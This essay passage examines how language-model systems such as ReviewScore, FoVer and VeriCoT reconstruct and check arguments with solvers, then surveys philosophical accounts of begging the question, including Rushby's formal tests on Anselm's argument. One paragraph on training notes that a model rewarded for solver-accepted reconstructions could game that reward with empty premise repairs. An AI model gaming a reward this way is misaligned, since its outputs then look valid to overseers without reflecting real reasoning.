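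Other fallacious arguments still have valid reconstructions. GPT-5.2 inserted an appeal to authority, a remark attributed to Anthony Fauci, into an argument against mandatory vaccination. The reconstruction includes the premises that Fauci made the remark and that, if he did, mandatory vaccination should be rejected. The system never checks whether he made it.

### Checking the premises of peer reviews

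*ReviewScore* goes further and asks whether the premises are true. Its purpose is to detect "misinformed" points in conference reviews: questions that the paper already answers, and criticisms that are incorrect or rest on incorrect premises. Criticisms with supporting reasons count as arguments, and a language model rebuilds each of them as follows:

1. The model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and stated reasons.
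2. With the paper at hand, it reconstructs the argument, adds unstated premises, translates everything into formulas with glosses, and writes a proof.
3. It selects the premises that the proof needs, adds any that are still missing, and writes a program for the solver Z3. It also judges whether the proof is circular.
4. Z3 tests whether the premises entail the conclusion.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English with the help of the glosses.
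6. It compares this English version with the original and judges whether it is faithful.

If the argument turns out to be circular, invalid or unfaithful, the model receives an explanation and starts again from step 2, for at most ten rounds. The model, not Z3, checks for circularity by looking for the conclusion itself among the premises. This check could miss a premise that is equivalent to the conclusion but looks different.

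With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every final reconstruction was valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average. Without feedback, 89.5% of the model's reconstructions were valid, and the average faithfulness rating was 2.9. The feedback loop took about three rounds on average, and 6.5% of arguments never passed both checks.

The perfect validity score is less impressive than it seems because the model is instructed in steps 2 and 3 to add any premises the proof lacks. The faithfulness score is more informative, but it can miss omissions. One reviewer complained that a paper didn't explain whether the model could break down unfamiliar problems or what made it combine the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction includes a premise about the first question but none stating that the second is open. The second question appears only as an alternative inside a conditional,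 yet *ReviewScore* presents the result as both valid and faithful. The last premise, that a paper lacks insights on key questions if it fails to provide them, is trivially true.

Ryu, Jang and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students to judge whether the premises were true, and the students spent 244 hours on the main annotation. The full dataset has 657 review points, including 422 arguments with a total of 1,748 annotated premises. Three people rated each item on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They rated an argument's premises only if they had given its reconstruction at least 4 for faithfulness. In the 40 papers of the main study, 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

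An argument counts as misinformed if at least one premise scores 1 or 2. A score of 3 means "no verdict", and the study treats such a premise as true. This gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable in a tool for catching their errors, but it also lets an argument pass even if its premises are unsupported.

The researchers then gave eight language models the annotators' task and measured their agreement with the annotators using two statistics. *F1* combines the share of flagged items that were misinformed with the share of misinformed items that the model flagged. *Kappa* measures agreement on the five-point scale beyond chance. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement. Across all review points, most models had an F1 of 0.4 to 0.5 and a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4.

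Models did better rating premises separately than rating a whole argument at once. The table gives F1 scores for arguments. In the last column, an argument counts as misinformed if any of its premises is false.

| Model | Whole argument at once | Individual premises | Argument judged from its premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
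| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Kappa also rose, from 0.12 to 0.39 for Gemini on individual premises. This is a good reason to split arguments into premises, even if the repair that makes them valid proves little. Some of the gain in the last column may come from the changed definition, since an argument with several premises has several chances to count as misinformed, and F1 tends to be higher when positive cases are more common.

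Even the better results include many errors. Gemini found 67% of the misinformed arguments, but only 36% of those it flagged were misinformed according to the annotators. An argument in the dataset has about four premises, and a judge that rejects any one of them rejects the argument. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of true premises, independently of one another, it would reject about 19% of arguments with four true premises. In one case, a reviewer had written that a method prompts the model with "let's do this step by step". All three annotators gave this premise a 5, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 2 because the actual wording was "Let's think step by step".

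The annotators often disagreed among themselves too. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, had a median of 0.49 across the five groups and a low of 0.25. Some disagreements between people and models were about values, such as whether a paper's findings are "somewhat trivial", where it is hard to identify a wrong answer. In other cases more evidence helped, and Claude Sonnet 4's F1 on arguments rose from 0.40 to 0.49 when it could also read the authors' reply to the review. The study ran models from 2024 and 2025 without extended reasoning, so current models may well do better.

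Human reviewers wrote these arguments, so the 15.2% doesn't measure how often a language model's premises are false. The method also applies to AI-written arguments, with the same main weakness: the loop can make an argument valid whoever wrote it, but somebody still has to judge the premises. Judging them is easier in peer review, because most disputed premises are about a paper that the judge can read, while a judge of the bridge argument may have no such document.

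The high faithfulness score may not carry over either. Ryu, Chu and colleagues tried the *ReviewScore* engine on newspaper columns, debating handbooks and arguments written by language models. Its reconstructions were still all valid, but the judge preferred them to the newer system's in only 21% of the comparisons without a tie. AI-written arguments may leave fewer premises to fill in, though. In the newer system's reconstructions, 38% of the premises in arguments by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were unstated, compared with 42% in the newspaper columns and 52% in a 2010 debating handbook.

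### Training on reconstructed arguments

If a model were rewarded for every reconstruction that a solver accepted, it could earn rewards by adding empty repairs. Ryu, Chu and colleagues avoid this particular problem by using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples instead of earning rewards. The examples come from 3,175 arguments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed with the new system. Language models wrote more than half of these arguments.

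The system selects for validity and faithfulness, but not for true premises. This is appropriate for the task, because replacing an author's false premise with a true one would misreport the argument. One training example contains an argument for animal experiments on the ground that the resulting medical breakthroughs "could not have been made in any other way", and the reconstruction repeats this large historical claim.

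After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt. But a judge found the ordinary Qwen3-8B more faithful than the trained version in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. An invalid reconstruction can be more faithful than a valid one if the original argument has a gap.

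The training also improved performance on most of seven other tasks, including judging argument quality and answering logic questions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 on a legal reasoning task when it was first fine-tuned on the reconstructions, up from 54.7 without that step. Ryu, Chu and colleagues do not report testing whether their trained models are better at recognizing false premises. Laying out the premises might help, as it did in *ReviewScore*, but recognizing a false premise about a bridge or a vaccine also takes knowledge of the subject.

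### Tying premises to sources

*FoVer* adds premises without checking their source. It translates a model's reasoning into formulas, lets the translating model add any "common knowledge" it considers necessary, and passes the result to Z3. The system rejects the translation if the added premises include the conclusion itself, but this never happened in the experiments.

Adding common-knowledge premises helps Z3 verify reasoning that people would call logical. On model-written answers to questions from the StrategyQA dataset, *FoVer* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human labels in 68% of cases with these additions and 53% without them. On ProofWriter, whose artificial puzzles often have rules that contradict real-world facts, the additions lowered accuracy from 94% to 91% because some clashed with the stated premises. These tests used only labels for logical correctness, so a false addition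 that is consistent with the other premises can help an answer pass. Pei and colleagues leave fact-checking to future work.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) requires every premise to come from the question, an accompanying document or common sense. The system translates a language model's reasoning into logical formulas one step at a time. If the solver can't derive a step from what is already established, a model looks for supporting premises in those three sources. The system reports a step as ungrounded if it finds no adequate premises, as a contradiction if the step conflicts with earlier ones, and as untranslatable if it can't express the step in logic.

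One of their examples concerns whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his father Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. His birth year and living arrangements come from the question, and the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year comes from common sense. The rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify comes from the document. If the document had no such rule, the system would report that step as ungrounded, whereas a formalizer free to add premises could have invented one.

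The solver still cannot check whether a premise is acceptable. Feng and colleagues point out that the system might list "the sky is purple" as something a reader must accept, so they have a language model review the premises. It checks whether the text supports the premises drawn from it, but checks common-sense premises only for whether they are acceptable in context. Across three datasets, it approved 87% to 96% of the premises from texts and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises. These figures are one model's ratings of premises that another model call had produced.

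The benefit varied by subject. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% of the reasoning on ProofWriter passed, and 94% of the answers with passing reasoning were correct, compared with 76% of all answers. On biomedical questions, 25% passed, and 84% of those answers were correct, compared with 81% overall. On tax law questions, only 15% passed, although 80% of all answers were correct. So a failure to pass is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and in biomedicine a pass adds little evidence that it is right.

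In the bridge example, such a system could trace premise 1 to an engineer's report and reject it if the report contained nothing about lorries, but it could not check whether the engineer was right. The principle that whatever damages the bridge should be barred would not be in the report and would have to come from common sense. The only check on it would then be whether a language model rates it acceptable, and the haulier may disagree with the model.

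Feng and colleagues also use the system's verdicts as a reward in training, so the model learns to prefer reasoning that passes over reasoning that fails. Together with fine-tuning on reasoning that had passed, this training raised the pass rate by a relative 18%. The reward favours conclusions that follow from premises the system can attribute to a source or to common sense. Reasoning that relies on the engineer's report can therefore earn the same reward even if the report is wrong.

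## What it is for an argument to beg the question

Even when somebody has checked every premise of a valid argument and found it true, the argument may give no reason to believe its conclusion. The simplest example has one premise:

> The council should bar heavy lorries.  
> So the council should bar heavy lorries.

No interpretation makes the premise true and the conclusion false, so the argument is valid. If the council really should bar heavy lorries, it is also sound. The Lean proof just hands back the premise:

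```
example (P : Prop) (p : P) : P := p
```

A councillor who was undecided before hearing this argument should be just as undecided afterwards. The argument begs the question, and an argument can do that even if it is valid and sound. Philosophers agree about this example, but they explain the fault in different ways, and their explanations lead to different verdicts once the premise and the conclusion are different sentences.

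### Asking for the point at issue

The phrase "beg the question" is an awkward translation of the Latin *petitio principii*, and the idea comes from the debating contests of ancient Greece. One speaker defended a thesis. The other asked yes-or-no questions and tried to refute the thesis from the answers, but could not simply ask the defender to concede the point at issue. Sparkes (1966) points out that the "beginning" in the Latin phrase is the thesis stated at the start, not the first premise.

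Aristotle treated begging the question as more than a breach of the rules of debate. According to *A Question of Begging* (Basu, 1986), Aristotle gave one account at the level of general opinion, in the *Topics*, and another for scientific proof, in the *Prior Analytics*, and considered the second the true one. On that account, a proof must go from what is better known to what is less well known, and people beg the question when they try to use a claim that is not self-evident to prove itself.

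Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, discusses modern versions of the debating rule. Two simple rules go a long way:

1. A speaker who faces the question "Why A?" may answer only with premises that the questioner already accepts.
2. A questioner may ask "Why A?" only if she does not accept A.

Suppose a haulier asks why the council should bar heavy lorries, and the answer is that they have no business on the bridge. He asks why not, and the answer is that the council should bar them. The rules block this circular argument. If he already accepted that the lorries have no business there, rule 2 doesn't let him ask the second question, and if he didn't, the first answer broke rule 1.

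The rules stop blocking circular arguments once speakers can withdraw what they have accepted. The haulier might accept the ban because lorries have no business there, and then withdraw his agreement to that reason while still accepting the ban. He may then ask for the reason again, and the other speaker may answer with the ban. Walton considers this legitimate because the withdrawal cancelled the first proof. But if the haulier had no other reason for accepting the ban, he should have withdrawn that as well, and the rules don't require this because they track only what he accepts, not why.

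People can also beg the question when reasoning alone. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, imagines someone who is convinced that a government follows a certain policy. When a leak suggests otherwise, he uses his conviction to infer that the leak is false. He then counts the falsehood of such leaks as evidence for his conviction, and dismisses the next leak because the earlier ones were false. His reasoning is clearly faulty, even though no questioner has granted him anything.

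### Restating the conclusion

On the *equivalence account*, an argument begs the question if one of its premises states the same proposition as its conclusion. In the standard example, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, someone argues that unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because it serves the community's interests for everyone to enjoy perfect liberty to express their sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion in different words.

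The account needs a test for when two sentences state the same proposition. Logical equivalence, which a solver can often establish, is too broad. All logical truths are equivalent because each is true under every interpretation, so every proof of one theorem of logic from another would beg the question.

Some arguments seem circular even though no premise restates the conclusion. In an example that Walton takes from earlier literature, a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks how she can know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith assures her that he is. "Jones can be trusted" and "Smith can be trusted" are different claims, but the manager still has only Smith's word. Wilson, who criticized the rival accounts, nonetheless preferred to use equivalence alone. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) replies that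 cases like Smith's are a distinct kind.

Equivalence may not be enough for the fault either. Ritola discusses this argument, which comes from John Woods:

> Jones is a man who has never married.  
> So Jones is a bachelor.

If the speaker learned from the municipal registers that Jones never married, this looks like a good answer to someone who asks why she thinks he is a bachelor. A defender of the equivalence account could say that the register provides all the evidence and the argument adds only a synonym. But the defender would then be conceding that the value of the exchange depends on where the speaker got the premise.

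### Premises that depend on the conclusion

John Biro proposed a *dependence account*, in which an argument begs the question if nobody can know one of its premises without knowing the conclusion. He later allowed "reasonably believe" in place of "know". Ritola illustrates this by picturing knowledge as a tree in which each claim rests on claims lower down. A premise begs the question if every path up to it passes through the conclusion.

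His example is a version of an old argument: "I clearly and distinctly perceive that there is a God, so there is a God." Suppose we know that we live either in a world where God guarantees our perceptions or in one where a demon corrupts them. Then nobody can trust the perception without first having reason to believe in God. This holds regardless of who gives the argument, or whether anyone does.

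Most claims about bachelors or bank customers can be learned in more than one way. The manager could have learned about Jones from a colleague. The speaker with the register had independent evidence, but Ritola also describes a speaker who has none. She decides that Jones is a bachelor because he looks like one, infers that he has never married, and forgets how she reached that conclusion. When someone later asks why she thinks Jones is a bachelor, she remembers that he has never married and gives that as her reason. Her argument is circular, though she doesn't notice, and it is word for word the same as the good argument given by the speaker with the register.

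David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong look at the reasons people actually base their beliefs on. Sanford requires that belief in the premise not result from belief in the conclusion. According to Ritola, *Begging the question* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1999) holds that an argument begs the question if belief in the premise depends on belief in the conclusion or on the reason for believing the conclusion.

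Sinnott-Armstrong added the second part because of cases like this one. A lawyer presents strong evidence that her client is innocent and then closes with "My client is innocent, because she is." The evidence would support her premise just as strongly if she privately thought her client guilty, so her reason for the premise doesn't depend on her believing the conclusion. Her closing argument still begs the question, because she has no reason for the premise that is separate from her reason for the conclusion.

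That second part is hard to limit. Ritola points out that if it covers every case in which we cannot accept the premises without also having a reason to accept the conclusion, it makes all deductive arguments suspect. He keeps both versions of the dependence account, one for claims that can be reached in only one way and one for the many claims where it matters how a person reached them.

Circular reasoning is also harmless in some settings. Walton gives the example of an economist who says that a state is in recession because people are leaving, that they are leaving because taxes are high, and that taxes are high because of unemployment in the recession. This fails as an argument that there is a recession, but as an explanation of a recession that everybody can see, it describes a feedback loop and may be correct. "Because" is used in both arguments and explanations, so anyone who formalizes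 such a passage first has to decide which it is.

### The purpose and the audience

Sanford (1972), in *Begging the Question*, observes that some arguments always beg the question, but that we usually make the charge with a certain listener or sort of listener in mind. An argument should raise that listener's reasonable confidence in the conclusion. Walton similarly holds that an argument begs the question when its circularity prevents it from removing the listener's doubts. Wilson objects that people also use arguments to solve puzzles or understand a text, so Walton's account applies only when someone is trying to prove something.

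Walton reports experiments by Lance Rips that suggest ordinary judgments similarly depend on context. Whether people found a line of reasoning circular depended partly on whether it was based on information the speakers had agreed on.

Frank Jackson asked in 1984 how stating a premise can persuade anyone. He answered that a speaker who asserts a premise signals that she has evidence for it, and the listener can rely on that evidence without seeing it. On his view, an argument begs the question if anyone sane who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs that make the evidence for the premises worthless. This fits the bachelor example well, because a listener who doubts that Jones is a bachelor has no reason to distrust a municipal register and so can rely on the speaker's evidence. In *A Pragmatic Definition of the Begging the Question Fallacy*, Vilaró rejects Jackson's suggestion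 that arguing has a purpose beyond rationally convincing the listener.

If begging the question depends on the listener, stubbornness might turn a good argument into a bad one, which would be odd. A survey of the bridge, for example, might beg the question against a haulier who distrusts every engineer in the country. Jackson's word "sane" excludes the worst cases. Sinnott-Armstrong asks instead which alternatives are at issue, but Ritola objects that not every challenge deserves an answer and that this account lacks a criterion for which ones do. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, replaces real audiences with an imagined "minimally competent" knower who never fails, and calls an argument question-begging if it could not possibly help that knower to learn anything. The verdict then depends on what counts as minimal competence, because a knower who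 saw every consequence of her beliefs at once could learn nothing from any deduction.

### "Either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5"

Philosophers of religion use examples like this to show that soundness is not enough:

> Either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5. 2 + 2 is not 5.  
> So God exists.

Reasonable Faith, a Christian apologetics site, has a version in which the alternative to God's existence is that the moon is made of green cheese. It calls the argument sound, since its author believes in God, but no good, because the only reason to believe the first premise is a prior belief in the conclusion. Compare an engineer's argument:

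> Either heavy lorries or frost cracked the arches. Frost did not.  
> So heavy lorries did.

Both arguments have the premises P ∨ Q and ¬Q, where ∨ means "or", and the conclusion P. The same proof shows that both are valid, but the second uses a detective's ordinary reasoning, which rules out one possibility and concludes the other.

The two arguments differ in how probable the first premise is compared with the conclusion. Suppose the pattern of the cracks leads the engineer to put the chance that lorries caused them at 48%, frost at 47% and something else at 5%. Her first premise, that lorries or frost caused the cracks, is then 95% probable, while her conclusion, that lorries did, is only 48% probable. If the weather records now rule out frost, the probability of her conclusion rises to 48/53, or about 91%. The argument about God doesn't make its conclusion any more probable. Everybody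 already knew that 2 + 2 is not 5, so the first premise was never more probable than "God exists".

The equivalence account has trouble with this pair. Neither first premise alone is equivalent to its conclusion. But once we accept that frost is not to blame, "lorries or frost" is true exactly when "lorries" is, and the same happens in the argument about God. Philosophers and logicians who rely on logical form disagree here. John Barker thought that arguments of this form do not beg the question, while Rushby (2020), who accepts the other premises first in the formal tests of *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, thinks they do. On both views, the engineer's argument and the theologian's get the same verdict.

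Dependence does separate them, but only relative to the evidence people have. Suppose a trustworthy logician seals two sentences in an envelope and tells you that at least one is true. You open it and read "God exists" and "2 + 2 = 5". You now have a reason to believe the first premise, that God exists or 2 + 2 = 5, that does not depend on believing in God, so the argument becomes a good one.

### Moore's hands

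In a lecture published in 1939, the philosopher G. E. Moore offered a proof that there is a world outside our minds. He held up one hand and then the other, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. Moore insisted that his premises differed from his conclusion, that he knew them to be true, and that the conclusion followed. He compared his proof to showing that a page contains misprints by pointing at them.

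On the equivalence account, Moore's argument does not beg the question, because "here is a hand" is a much stronger claim than "there are external things". On the dependence account, it seems to. His reason for the premise is the experience of seeing a hand, and Ritola argues that this experience shows that there is an external world only if we assume that the hand is in it. The misprints example does not have this problem, since nobody who doubts that a page has misprints doubts that there is a page.

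Sinnott-Armstrong's attention to alternatives helps here. Seeing a hand is a good reason to believe that it is a hand rather than a foot, but not obviously a reason to believe that it is a real hand rather than a mere appearance of one. Moore's demonstration would settle whether he still had hands for an audience that had heard he lost both in an accident, but it assumes what an audience of sceptics questions. A defender of the objective version of dependence could answer that these are two different arguments in the same words.

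It may still be reasonable for Moore to believe his conclusion because of his hands. According to *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question* (Hazlett, 2006), a person's reasoning can be permissible even when they could not present it as an argument without begging the question. If that is right, Moore's argument could beg the question against the sceptic without making his own belief unreasonable.

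### Mill's charge against the syllogism

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that every syllogism begs the question when used to prove its conclusion. One example is the argument that all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal. Mill thought nobody can be sure that all humans are mortal while still doubting that Socrates is. In his view, our real evidence is that many other people have died, and we infer directly from their deaths that Socrates is mortal. The sentence about all humans is only a convenient note of the inferences that such evidence justifies.

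Whether this is right depends on how people come to accept the general premise. Consider an argument about a single vehicle:

> Every heavy lorry damages the bridge, and the brewery's new lorry is heavy.  
> So the brewery's new lorry damages the bridge.

If the council established the first premise by driving every heavy lorry in the district across the bridge, including the brewery's, then Mill is right, because the test of that lorry is part of the evidence for the premise. But an engineer might have calculated the effect of heavy axles on the arches without knowing about the brewery. Given that the lorry is heavy, the general premise cannot be true unless the conclusion is also true. The premise contains the conclusion in that logical sense, but it does not follow that anyone had to accept the conclusion first. Ritola makes the same point about a piece of metal that expands when heated,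 since physics can support the general law without a test of that piece.

Mill could answer that the engineer's calculation directly supports the claim about the brewery's lorry, so the general premise is unnecessary. Perhaps it is, but including an unnecessary premise is a much less serious fault than begging the question.

A second reply is that people do not see everything that follows from what they accept. A well-known puzzle shows this. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is a married person looking at her. Yet many people who accept all the premises answer that we cannot tell, because we do not know whether Anne is married.

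Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter drew a related distinction in 2015 in writing about Anselm's ontological argument, an eleventh-century attempt to prove God's existence from the idea of a greatest conceivable being. In passages that Rushby quotes, they call it odd to demand a deductive argument whose conclusion is not contained in its premises, since "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat." They therefore think it untenable to accuse proofs of God's existence of begging the question. But they say an argument can be persuasive only if we can accept its premises without already recognizing that the conclusion follows, so the conclusion has to be "hidden". Rushby agrees that the conclusion must be contained in the premises and hidden, but he thinks the accusation can still be fair if the conclusion is poorly hidden.

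Hiding explains what we gain from the puzzle about Anne, but an argument can also persuade without hiding its conclusion. Anyone who hears the engineer's two premises about frost sees the conclusion at once, and the argument is still persuasive because the council did not know the premises before. Nor does hiding a conclusion give it support. An author could bury "heavy lorries should be barred" under three pages of definitions so well that no councillor recognized it. If the only reason to accept those definitions was the wish to bar lorries, the councillors might be surprised to find the conclusion there, but they would have no more reason to accept it.

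### What the formulas leave out

Formalizing the exchange at the bank removes its circularity. Rushby writes it with three premises: whoever a trusted person vouches for is trusted, Jones vouches for Smith, and Smith vouches for Jones. It does not follow that Smith is trusted, because all three premises are true under an interpretation in which nobody is trusted. Rushby concludes that the argument is simply invalid.

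A formalizer who has to produce a valid argument will repair this one by adding the premise that Jones can be trusted. The checker then accepts the argument, which doesn't look circular because no formula shows that the added premise came from Smith. If the manager has known Jones for twenty years and trusts him, the same formulas represent an argument that should satisfy her.

A program can detect some of the cases covered by the equivalence account. It can check whether a premise and the conclusion are the same formula, and a solver can often show that they entail each other. The other accounts depend on where a premise came from and what the audience doubts, as the two arguments with "or" and the two speakers who called Jones a bachelor illustrate. A formalizer could add sentences stating these facts, such as "the claim that Jones can be trusted rests on Smith's word", but a checker would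 accept them as further premises whether or not they were true.

Sanford's version faces a further difficulty when a language model has written the argument. It depends on whether the author's belief in the premise results from belief in the conclusion, and it is unclear whether a model has beliefs that rest on one another in this way. A reader can leave that open and still assess the argument. The councillor who receives the model's case for a ban can ask whether there is any evidence that lorries damage the bridge, and whether, if she were still undecided about lorries, she would accept that whatever damages the bridge should be barred.

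## Formal tests for question-begging premises

An argument's formulas determine how much each premise adds to the conclusion, though they do not show why anyone accepts the premises. If a premise is equivalent to the conclusion, given the other premises, a reader has good reason to ask where it came from. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, based three tests on this idea and applied them to Anselm's ontological argument.

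By his informal standard, a premise begs the question if it contains the conclusion, or a key step of the proof, so openly that the argument could not surprise or persuade anyone. To make this exact, let C be the conclusion, Q the suspect premise and P all the other premises. The argument is valid, so P and Q together entail C.

- Q begs the question *strictly* if Q and C are equivalent given P.
- Q begs the question *weakly* if Q and C become equivalent once a plausible extra premise joins P.
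- Q begs the question *indirectly* if it supplies exactly what the proof still lacks at a key step, after nothing but routine moves.

### The strict test on the bridge argument

Since P and Q already entail C, the strict test only has to check whether P and C entail Q. Rushby takes the other premises, P, as given because the argument could drop them if Q were equivalent to C without them.

Let Q be the rule that whatever damages the bridge should be barred. In the strict test, a solver searches for an interpretation in which premise 1 and the conclusion are true but Q is false. It finds one with a single object, a load of road salt that damages the bridge, is not a heavy lorry and should not be barred. Premise 1 and the conclusion are both true because this interpretation contains no heavy lorries, but the salt makes Q false, so Q passes the test. Premise 1 also passes, because a heavy lorry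 that should be barred might do no damage.

Now suppose the author replaces the rule with a narrower one, that heavy lorries that damage the bridge should be barred:

> ∀x ((H(x) and D(x)) → B(x))

The argument is still valid. But if every heavy lorry should be barred, then so should the heavy lorries that damage the bridge. The conclusion therefore entails the narrower rule, and the strict test flags it.

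The test also flags the empty repair, "if P, then C", whatever P and C are. Suppose P is true. If C is true, then "if P, then C" is true as well. And if "if P, then C" is true, C follows from it together with P. So given P, the two are equivalent. In Lean the proof takes one line:

```
example (P C : Prop) (p : P) : (P → C) ↔ C :=
  ⟨fun q => q p, fun c _ => c⟩
```

The empty repair, "if P, then C", is the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, so any other premise that does so implies it. Such a premise fails the strict test exactly when it also follows from "P and C". The narrower rule fails for this reason, and so does the conclusion itself. The general rule passes because it also covers road salt, which premise 1 and the conclusion leave open.

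This makes the strict test a good detector of empty repairs, but it also flags some innocent premises:

> The gauge on the arch reads over five millimetres. If it does, the arch is moving.  
> So the arch is moving.

The second premise is "if P, then C", so the test flags it. But the engineer may have tried the gauge on a hundred other bridges, which would give her a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on whether this arch is moving.

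The test can also miss blatant cases, such as the premise "every heavy lorry should be barred, and Paris is in France". This premise passes because premise 1 and the conclusion do not entail that Paris is in France. John Barker proposed a simpler test that catches it. He called an argument *simplistic* if one of its premises entails the conclusion by itself, and held that all and only simplistic arguments beg the question. He therefore held that arguments like the engineer's about lorries and frost do not beg the question. Rushby finds that peculiar, because replacing "lorries or frost cracked the arches" with "lorries cracked the arches" leaves the premises as a whole equivalent but makes Barker's test flag the argument.

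### Premises that are stronger than necessary

Rushby's weak test is meant to catch premises that go undetected because they are stronger than necessary or because the other premises are too weak. If we add "Paris is in France" to P, the padded premise becomes equivalent to the conclusion. Everyone accepts the addition, so the premise begs the question weakly.

Deriving the general rule that whatever damages the bridge should be barred requires a more substantial extra premise, that only heavy lorries damage the bridge. If that is true, anything that damages the bridge is a heavy lorry, and according to the conclusion, every heavy lorry should be barred. The weak test flags the rule because the extra premise and the conclusion together entail it.

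| Suspect premise, used together with "every heavy lorry damages the bridge" | Entails the conclusion alone | Strict test | Extra premise for weak begging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every heavy lorry should be barred | Yes | Flagged | None needed |
| Every heavy lorry should be barred, and Paris is in France | Yes | Passes | Paris is in France |
| If every heavy lorry damages the bridge, every heavy lorry should be barred | No | Flagged | None needed |
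| Heavy lorries that damage the bridge should be barred | No | Flagged | None needed |
| Whatever damages the bridge should be barred | No | Passes | Only heavy lorries damage the bridge |

The last flag matters if only heavy lorries have ever harmed the bridge, because the general rule then applies to exactly the same vehicles as the conclusion and its general wording adds nothing. If salt and frost damage the bridge too, the extra premise is false and the council can ignore the flag.

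An extra premise of this kind always exists, because "if C, then Q" always works. In this example, it is "if every heavy lorry should be barred, so should whatever damages the bridge". Rushby acknowledges that someone with enough ingenuity can find weak begging in any premise, so a person has to judge whether the extra premise is plausible and innocuous. A solver can confirm that the extra premise has the claimed effect, but not that anyone ought to accept it.

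### Anselm's argument in PVS

Rushby analyzed the argument in PVS, a verification system that engineers mostly use to check software and hardware designs. The argument, from chapter II of Anselm's *Proslogion*, runs roughly as follows. We can think of a being so great that none is greater. If it does not exist in reality, we can think of a greater one that does, so the first was not the greatest. Therefore, it exists in reality.

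The formal version is about beings "in the understanding", meaning whatever we can think of. Let R(x) stand for "x exists in reality", and define G(x) as "no being is greater than x". With ∃x for "for some x", the two premises, under Rushby's names for them, are:

> ExUnd: ∃x G(x)  
> Greater1: ∀x (¬R(x) → ∃y (y is greater than x))

ExUnd puts a greatest being in the understanding. According to Greater1, whatever does not exist in reality has something greater than it.

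This first version is Rushby's rendering of Oppenheimer and Zalta's 1991 paper *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, which takes Anselm to mean "*that* than which none greater can be conceived", so its conclusion is about a single being. A phrase like "the greatest being" refers to something only if exactly one thing fits it. ExUnd guarantees at least one. To rule out a second, the formalization assumes that of any two different beings, one is greater than the other.

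The argument is valid. Let g be the greatest being. If g did not exist in reality, Greater1 would supply something greater than g, and there is no such thing. The strict test asks for a proof in the other direction, from the conclusion to Greater1:

1. Assume the conclusion, that g exists in reality.
2. Take any being x that does not exist in reality. Then x is not g.
3. Of two different beings one is greater, so either x is greater than g or g is greater than x.
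4. Nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x.
5. So everything that does not exist in reality has something greater than it, which is Greater1.

Proofs checked in PVS show that Greater1 and the conclusion are equivalent given the other assumptions, so Greater1 strictly begs the question. Rushby credits Paweł Garbacz with noticing this first, in 2012.

Greater1 is logically equivalent to "if nothing is greater than x, then x exists in reality", or ∀x (G(x) → R(x)). This makes the result less surprising, because the conclusion follows directly from ExUnd and this reversed version. Rushby regards the original wording as a thin disguise for the reversed premise, but in discussing the informal argument he also gives a reason to excuse it. Anselm's wording suggests why somebody might believe the premise, namely that a real thing is greater than an imaginary one, whereas the reversed version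 offers no reason. Logically equivalent premises can therefore differ in how well they persuade, and a prover cannot detect the difference.

### "Something than which nothing is greater"

Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter think Anselm meant *something* than which nothing is greater, not *that* than which nothing is greater. Their first version therefore drops the assumption that, of any two beings, one is greater. The premises are still ExUnd and Greater1, but the conclusion is now that at least one being is both G and R.

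Greater1 passes the strict test in this version. Suppose there are two beings, neither greater than the other, and only the first exists in reality. ExUnd and the conclusion are both true, because nothing is greater than the first being and it exists in reality. But Greater1 is false, because the second being does not exist in reality and nothing is greater than it.

Rushby objects that these premises constrain greatness too little. They would be true even if nothing were greater than anything else, which he confirms in PVS with an interpretation in which the beings are the natural numbers. All the numbers exist in reality and none is greater than another in the relevant sense, so any number can serve as Anselm's God, and Rushby uses 42 in his slides for a talk, *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm’s Ontological Argument*.

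He therefore adds the condition that a being than which nothing is greater must be greater than every other being. With this condition, PVS can again prove Greater1 from the conclusion, so Greater1 weakly begs the question.

The condition rules out the interpretation with the numbers, but it also implies that at most one being is G. If two different beings were both G, the condition would make each greater than the other, but nothing is greater than a being that is G. This restores the uniqueness that Eder and Ramharter had removed. Requiring only that some being be greater than some other would not give Rushby his result. If we add to the two-being example a third being that is imaginary and lesser than the first, then one being is greater than another and the conclusion is still true, but Greater1 is still false because nothing is greater than the second being. A monotheist might accept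 the stronger condition anyway, but it is a substantial claim, and somebody who rejects it can also reject the charge of weak begging.

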